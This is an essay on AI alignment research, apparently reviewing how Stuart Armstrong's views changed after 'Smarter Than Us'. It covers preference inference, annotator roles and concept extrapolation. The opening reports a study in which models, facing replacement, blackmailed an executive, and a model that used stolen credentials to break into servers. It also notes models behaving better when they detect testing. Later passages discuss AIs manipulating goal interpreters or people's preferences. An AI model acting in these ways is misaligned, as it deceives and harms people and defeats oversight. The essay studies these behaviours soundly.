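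*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies under more pressure, giving them control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, so the problem was not that they lacked a definition of blackmail or had to be told it was wrong. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the 96 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

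The problem persists in more capable models. Fortune reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had used stolen credentials to break into another company's servers, even though it could presumably have explained why people object to that.

Good test scores are not conclusive either, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better then than they would elsewhere.

Even so, a safe AI may not need exactly human motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares such an AI to image classifiers, which people can rely on for many purposes even though they make mistakes no person would make. An AI with "strange alien drives" might likewise behave well enough in practice. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it still calls it extremely dangerous to trust such drives to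 stop a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power. An image classifier can be useful with a 1 per cent failure rate, but that rate is too high for an AI that has repeated chances to seize power.

### Whose judgements the training represents

Even a model that reliably acted on what it had learned would raise the old question in moral philosophy of whose values it should have. Developers have answered this question in practice, but they haven't settled it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who judge a model's answers. They might judge as the designers would, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have authority of their own because they represent the public.

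Whether judges stand in for the designers or represent the public affects who is chosen and how their disagreements are treated. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they preferred judges who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic's researchers let judges decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement. Suppose 60 per cent of judges think an answer is acceptable and 40 per cent find it offensive. A developer using judges as stand-ins can treat the minority view as mostly noise, but one who wants to learn what the public thinks needs to record the split as well as the majority verdict.

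Coyne finds that developers often mix these roles, or ask for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without telling the judges whose standard to apply. He warns that a company could present its model as the product of independent judgement while keeping control of the result, and so appear less responsible for the harm it does. He recommends deciding separately for each kind of question, so that experts could judge medical accuracy, for example, and a representative panel could judge what is offensive. That is a workable compromise for a product, but it leaves open what the panel may decide for people who disagree with it, which would be a question about who governs if an AI had as much power as Armstrong imagines.

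### When the options are beyond human concepts

All these methods depend on people being able to judge what an AI proposes. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a case where they cannot. He sets aside whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow instructions, and argues that people would struggle to give it sensible ones because it would have options they could not imagine. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he illustrates the problem with imaginary humans who serve ants.

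In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, which rules out the farms but also prevents the humans from treating a fungus that is wiping out the colonies. In a third, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand physics, and decides that some of them would like to travel close to the speed of light. The question may not have an answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

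People may turn out to be better off than the ants in the analogy because, unlike ants, they can ask an AI to explain its plan, compare the answers of several AIs, or refuse whatever they don't understand. Conitzer allows that AI might not get so far ahead of people, or might do so in only some respects, and he thinks today's methods are worth improving for those cases. But his stories show a limit to Barnett's evidence. GPT-4 could match human judgments of outcomes because people had written about similar ones, but nobody has written about the outcomes that only a superintelligent machine would think of.

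He suggests that aligning such a machine really well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that it would require solving every problem in philosophy. This is close to what Armstrong wrote in 2014, but it concerns a much more powerful machine than the human-level AI his book begins with. The term comes from computer science, where researchers believe that no fast method can solve every case of an "NP-complete" problem exactly. Airlines and delivery companies face such problems every day, and use methods that find good answers without finding the best one. Whether a good answer would be enough for a superintelligent machine depends on how much damage a small error does when the machine optimises hard, which the claim of fragility was meant to settle.

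## What Armstrong has revised since 2014

In *Smarter Than Us*, programmers give a machine its values by writing them down. By the end of 2017 Armstrong was studying how a machine could instead learn what people want by watching what they do. He found that watching alone is not enough, and most of his later work on values is about what to add to it.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

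Researchers had already built programs that infer a person's goals from their actions. Most of these programs assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, such as fearing losses too much or planning only a little way ahead. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a program could learn without being given information in advance about how rational the person was.

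They describe a person with two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π.

The machine can observe only π. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. Perhaps she wants to stay dry and plans sensibly, which is the pair (p, R). Perhaps she wants to get wet but always chooses the worst way to do it, which is the pair (−p, −R). Here −p treats every reward as its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel. Or perhaps she wants nothing, with a reward of zero for everything, and carries the umbrella by reflex.

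All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, including ones nobody has tried yet, so watching Anna for longer wouldn't help tell them apart. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. Choosing the wrong account could do harm, since a machine that acted on the second one would take Anna's umbrella away. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

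When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The reflex account is barely longer than that program because it adds only a reward of zero. The perverse account adds only two minus signs to the sensible one.

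Suppose the shortest program for Anna's behaviour is a million bits long, the reflex account adds 100 bits and the sensible account adds 10,000. The formal version of the rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so it makes the sensible account 2^9,900 times less likely than the reflex account, in which Anna wants nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is much longer. They argue for this from what such an account has to contain, including the exact strength of every bias. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is serious on its own because it leaves the machine without a good reason to prefer helping Anna to thwarting her.

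People often agree when they judge each other's aims, so they must share some premises that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One might be that a person who screams probably dislikes what is happening. The two researchers see their result as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

A machine might be better at working out what someone wants if it could see their reasoning. In an example from an appendix, Alice calls a bet at poker with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. Her reasoning would show which explanation is right, but only to a reader who knew what each symbol in it stood for.

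In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong set out to synthesise a person's preferences into a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome. He did not think people already had such a scale. In a September 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said there was no "true essence of human value" and that people's values contradict each other when anyone tries to formalise them. An AI would have to construct a reasonable extension of those values. This is less demanding than the book's task of getting every part right, because more than one construction could be acceptable.

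### The assumptions GPT-3 had picked up

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that the impossibility result mattered in practice. He pointed to a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake.

Armstrong agreed about Kasparov. But he had tried to lose to his young daughter and sometimes failed because he couldn't get her to see the trick on offer. Someone who saw only his moves could have misread his intentions. The two games differ in context, and a machine has to learn from somewhere what context means, for example that people care more about real dollars than about Monopoly money.

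He then tried both cases on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In the first prompt, Kasparov played Deep Blue for $700,000 and moved his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, and mentioned his love of the game, the money and the prestige. In the second prompt, Kasparov made the same move against his young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage to play. GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

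The second half of the prompt reveals the answer by mentioning the encouragement. Still, GPT-3's answer had to draw on the fact that a father who wants to encourage a child may not want to beat her, which nobody had programmed in. Armstrong concluded that language models have absorbed people's normative assumptions from text and can supply this information, which behaviour alone does not provide. The theorem still holds, but he now thought that language models overcame the practical problem, provided that a model's words refer to the right things in the world and its concepts extend to new situations as people would want.

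One commenter thought the first caveat unnecessary, arguing that "dogs are mammals" is more common in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a good enough language model learns about the world by learning about text. Armstrong replied that an AI could have a correct map of the world and still be under pressure to change what the words in its goals mean, because "ensure human flourishing" is much easier to achieve if "human" and "flourishing" can mean something else. The commenter answered that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled the one interpreting it. Armstrong replied that if the two were separate, the first could manipulate or fool the second. His reply is persuasive if the AI is a strong optimiser, but it has little to do with a chatbot that answers one question about chess.

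The commenter also expected natural concepts to extend well to new cases. Others pointed out that people already disagree about what "flourishing" means, so it is hard to say what a correct extension would be.

Another reader found that the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback gave the sensible answers Armstrong had reported, while the original version gave creative but unhelpful ones. The model may have learned the assumptions from text, but it apparently needed feedback from human judges to use them reliably, and OpenAI chose the judges and what to ask of them.

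### Keeping several meanings of a goal

Armstrong had already founded a company in Oxford with Rebecca Gorman to work on the second caveat. The company, Aligned AI, is a benefit corporation that launched in February 2022, according to the topic page *Aligned AI*. In a question-and-answer session that March, Armstrong said the company considered value extrapolation "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". Value extrapolation means correctly extending a concept or value learned in familiar situations to new ones. He later called it concept extrapolation and, by 2026, value generalisation.

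*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman et al., 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, also argues that concept extrapolation is necessary for alignment. The concepts an AI relies on can break down as the world changes, which the primer calls model splintering. The claim that concept extrapolation is nearly sufficient is weaker than it sounds. An AI that extended human values correctly to every situation and acted on them would be aligned more or less by definition, so nearly all the difficulty is in building one.

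*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes a two-step method in which the AI keeps all the generalisations that fit its training data and then picks a safe one. The standard example is a program that learns to tell lions from huskies using images in which the lions are always in the desert and the huskies are in the snow. A program that has learned to recognise sand will score as well as one that has learned to recognise lions, until it is tested on a lion in the snow. Aligned AI wants the program to detect that there are two rules, and that they now conflict, before it acts on either.

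On AXRP, Armstrong described a similar test with faces. The smiling faces have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". If the AI gains the power to change the writing, it can earn its reward by putting "happy" on a miserable face. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* presents a test Aligned AI released for image classifiers facing this kind of ambiguity.

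The first step is harder than it looks with only two rules. Armstrong gave the example of images that show either one zero above another or one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could also classify the images by any curve of either zero. New unlabeled images can narrow the choice. If some show a zero above a 1, the program learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. It can ignore the individual curves of a zero if they always appear together.

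For lions, the second step is easy, because a person can say that they meant the animal. The method would also have helped in the earlier example, where a machine had 100 units to spend on a good future. The machine would keep one rule by which people can have enough of part 1 and another by which they can't, detect that the rules give different answers about spending all 100 units there, and ask a person. But it would have to generate the right rule first, and the person would have to understand the question.

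Armstrong's favourite evidence that values can be extended well is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. A commenter on the company's launch objected that people extend their values fairly well when others of similar power can stop them, and that nobody knows how well they would do otherwise. Armstrong replied that he didn't put much weight on the human example except as something to investigate. He told AXRP that whether values can be extended safely to extreme situations was "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

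The published experiments are still modest. In 2026 Armstrong reported that an algorithm had separated tanks from dark skies in images where the two always appeared together. He admitted that a standard image model with enough training data could probably do the same, though it would rely on having seen similar pictures before.

### Whether an AI would change what people want

Armstrong wrote in the book that an AI "will be compelled" to change people's preferences. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann work out when this would happen. Their machine tries to give a person as much reward as possible but isn't quite sure what the person wants. It can leave the person alone, or it can override them, by anything from propaganda to brain surgery, so that they pursue some new wish. Let ε be the small probability that someone altered in this way really does want the new thing. Overriding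 is then worth

ε × (value of fully satisfying the new wish) + (1 − ε) × (value of the result by the old wishes).

Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 50 points. The machine chooses a new wish that is very easy to satisfy and worth 1,000 points, and pursuing it lowers the score on the old wishes by only 5, to 45. If ε is 0.01, overriding the person scores 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 45 = 54.55. The machine therefore overrides them even though it is 99 per cent sure that they don't want the new thing. If the person is less than fully rational, the machine doesn't need this gamble, because it can gain by turning them into someone who pursues their old wishes perfectly.

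This argument is better than the book's but narrower. It applies to a machine that maximises expected reward, has the power to alter people and gives no weight to leaving their minds alone. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet account for self-determination. By their definition, a machine overrides a person even if it only fails to make them perfectly rational, though most people would say it had left that person alone.

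The same appendix describes a much more ordinary case, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the product. Armstrong took this concern into politics in March 2023, when he wrote *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* with Matija Franklin, Gorman and Hal Ashton. According to its summary on the OECD's contributor page *Stuart Armstrong*, algorithms sometimes "hack" preferences and change the person. The word "sometimes" makes this claim easier to defend than "will be compelled", and the claim no longer depends on a human-level AI.

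Armstrong returned to manipulation in *Value generalisation theory of change* (August 2026). He argues that people would want an AI to tell them "do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if that were true, but would not want it to create the situation. He also expects future situations for which nobody yet has a standard for what counts as pressure or trickery. An AI that shared people's present values exactly could push them into such a situation without regarding this as manipulation.

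### Changes he has stated and changes he has not

Armstrong's clearest change of mind is about timelines. In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), he writes that he had thought GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was on the verge of human-level AI and that engineers would soon fix its flaws. "It didn't turn out that way", he adds, though AI still feels to him as if it is on the verge. He had also accepted the correction to his timeline study, which changed his view of the evidence but was not a new forecast.

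Armstrong now thinks language models lack "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people plan in unfamiliar situations without losing track of what is going on. In one test, he gave a Claude model a story in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says this one is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude argued that the victim was human. Its answer mentioned Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped, but never suggested that the victim might be a chicken.

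Most human readers would probably have missed the chicken too, since Armstrong wrote the story to mislead. A commenter added that people in the room would have seen the bird, while Claude had only a few words to go on. Armstrong replied that self-driving cars still need human oversight because they can't cope consistently with new situations. He conceded that people who expect steady improvement and people who see endless patching can both find strong confirmation in the evidence.

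Another reader argued that language models copy human psychology from text, so their values should generalise about as widely as people's do unless later training damages them. That would be enough for many purposes, but the models would also copy the human habit of cutting corners when nobody is looking.

Armstrong has also revised his view of his own earlier research, which tried to solve alignment a piece at a time. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, he says that these methods "kind of work", but only for very limited systems. For example, an AI that is indifferent to being switched off won't stop anyone from pressing the off button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. He now believes that alignment can't be divided into simpler problems unless the AI can generalise values. In 2014 he told Goertzel that philosophy would divide alignment into smaller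 problems, one of which was how to model fuzzy human concepts. That problem has since come to include most of the others. He doesn't mention the exchange, so this reversal is an inference from the two positions.

Armstrong has also backed away, without announcing it, from the book's claim that programmers must solve nearly all of moral philosophy. In *Value generalisation theory of change* he calls the rigour of formal plans "an illusion", because it lasts only as long as their definitions fit the world. He argues that an AI that generalised properly could work from a short list of principles, much as Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* can obey an order to destroy the ring without being told not to kill everyone on the way.

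Elsewhere in his 2026 plans, Armstrong says that an AI working for someone doesn't need to settle fundamental ethics, only the norms of its job, such as not defrauding people and asking when unsure. This differs from the book partly because he has given the AI a smaller job. The AI in the book was going to hold more power than any human ever had.

Armstrong has kept the book's distinction between knowing the right values and caring about them. In *Value generalisation 2* he writes that working out the right values does no good if the AI follows completely different ones. He also still expects a strong optimiser to search out the places where its goals are badly defined, which is the main danger behind the claim that values are fragile. This is why he wants generalisation built into the AI's goals from the start.

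In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, a sequel posted on 31 August, Armstrong (2026) asks for investment or grants and a small research team to do this. As with the book, he would benefit if readers accepted his argument. He expects success to make AI more capable as well as safer, so he wants to start while models are still weak. He leans towards a company with an ethics board that would own the dangerous inventions and could block their use. But he admits the board would have little real power if the staff were ready to leave for a partner organisation and continue the work there, and gives OpenAI as the example.
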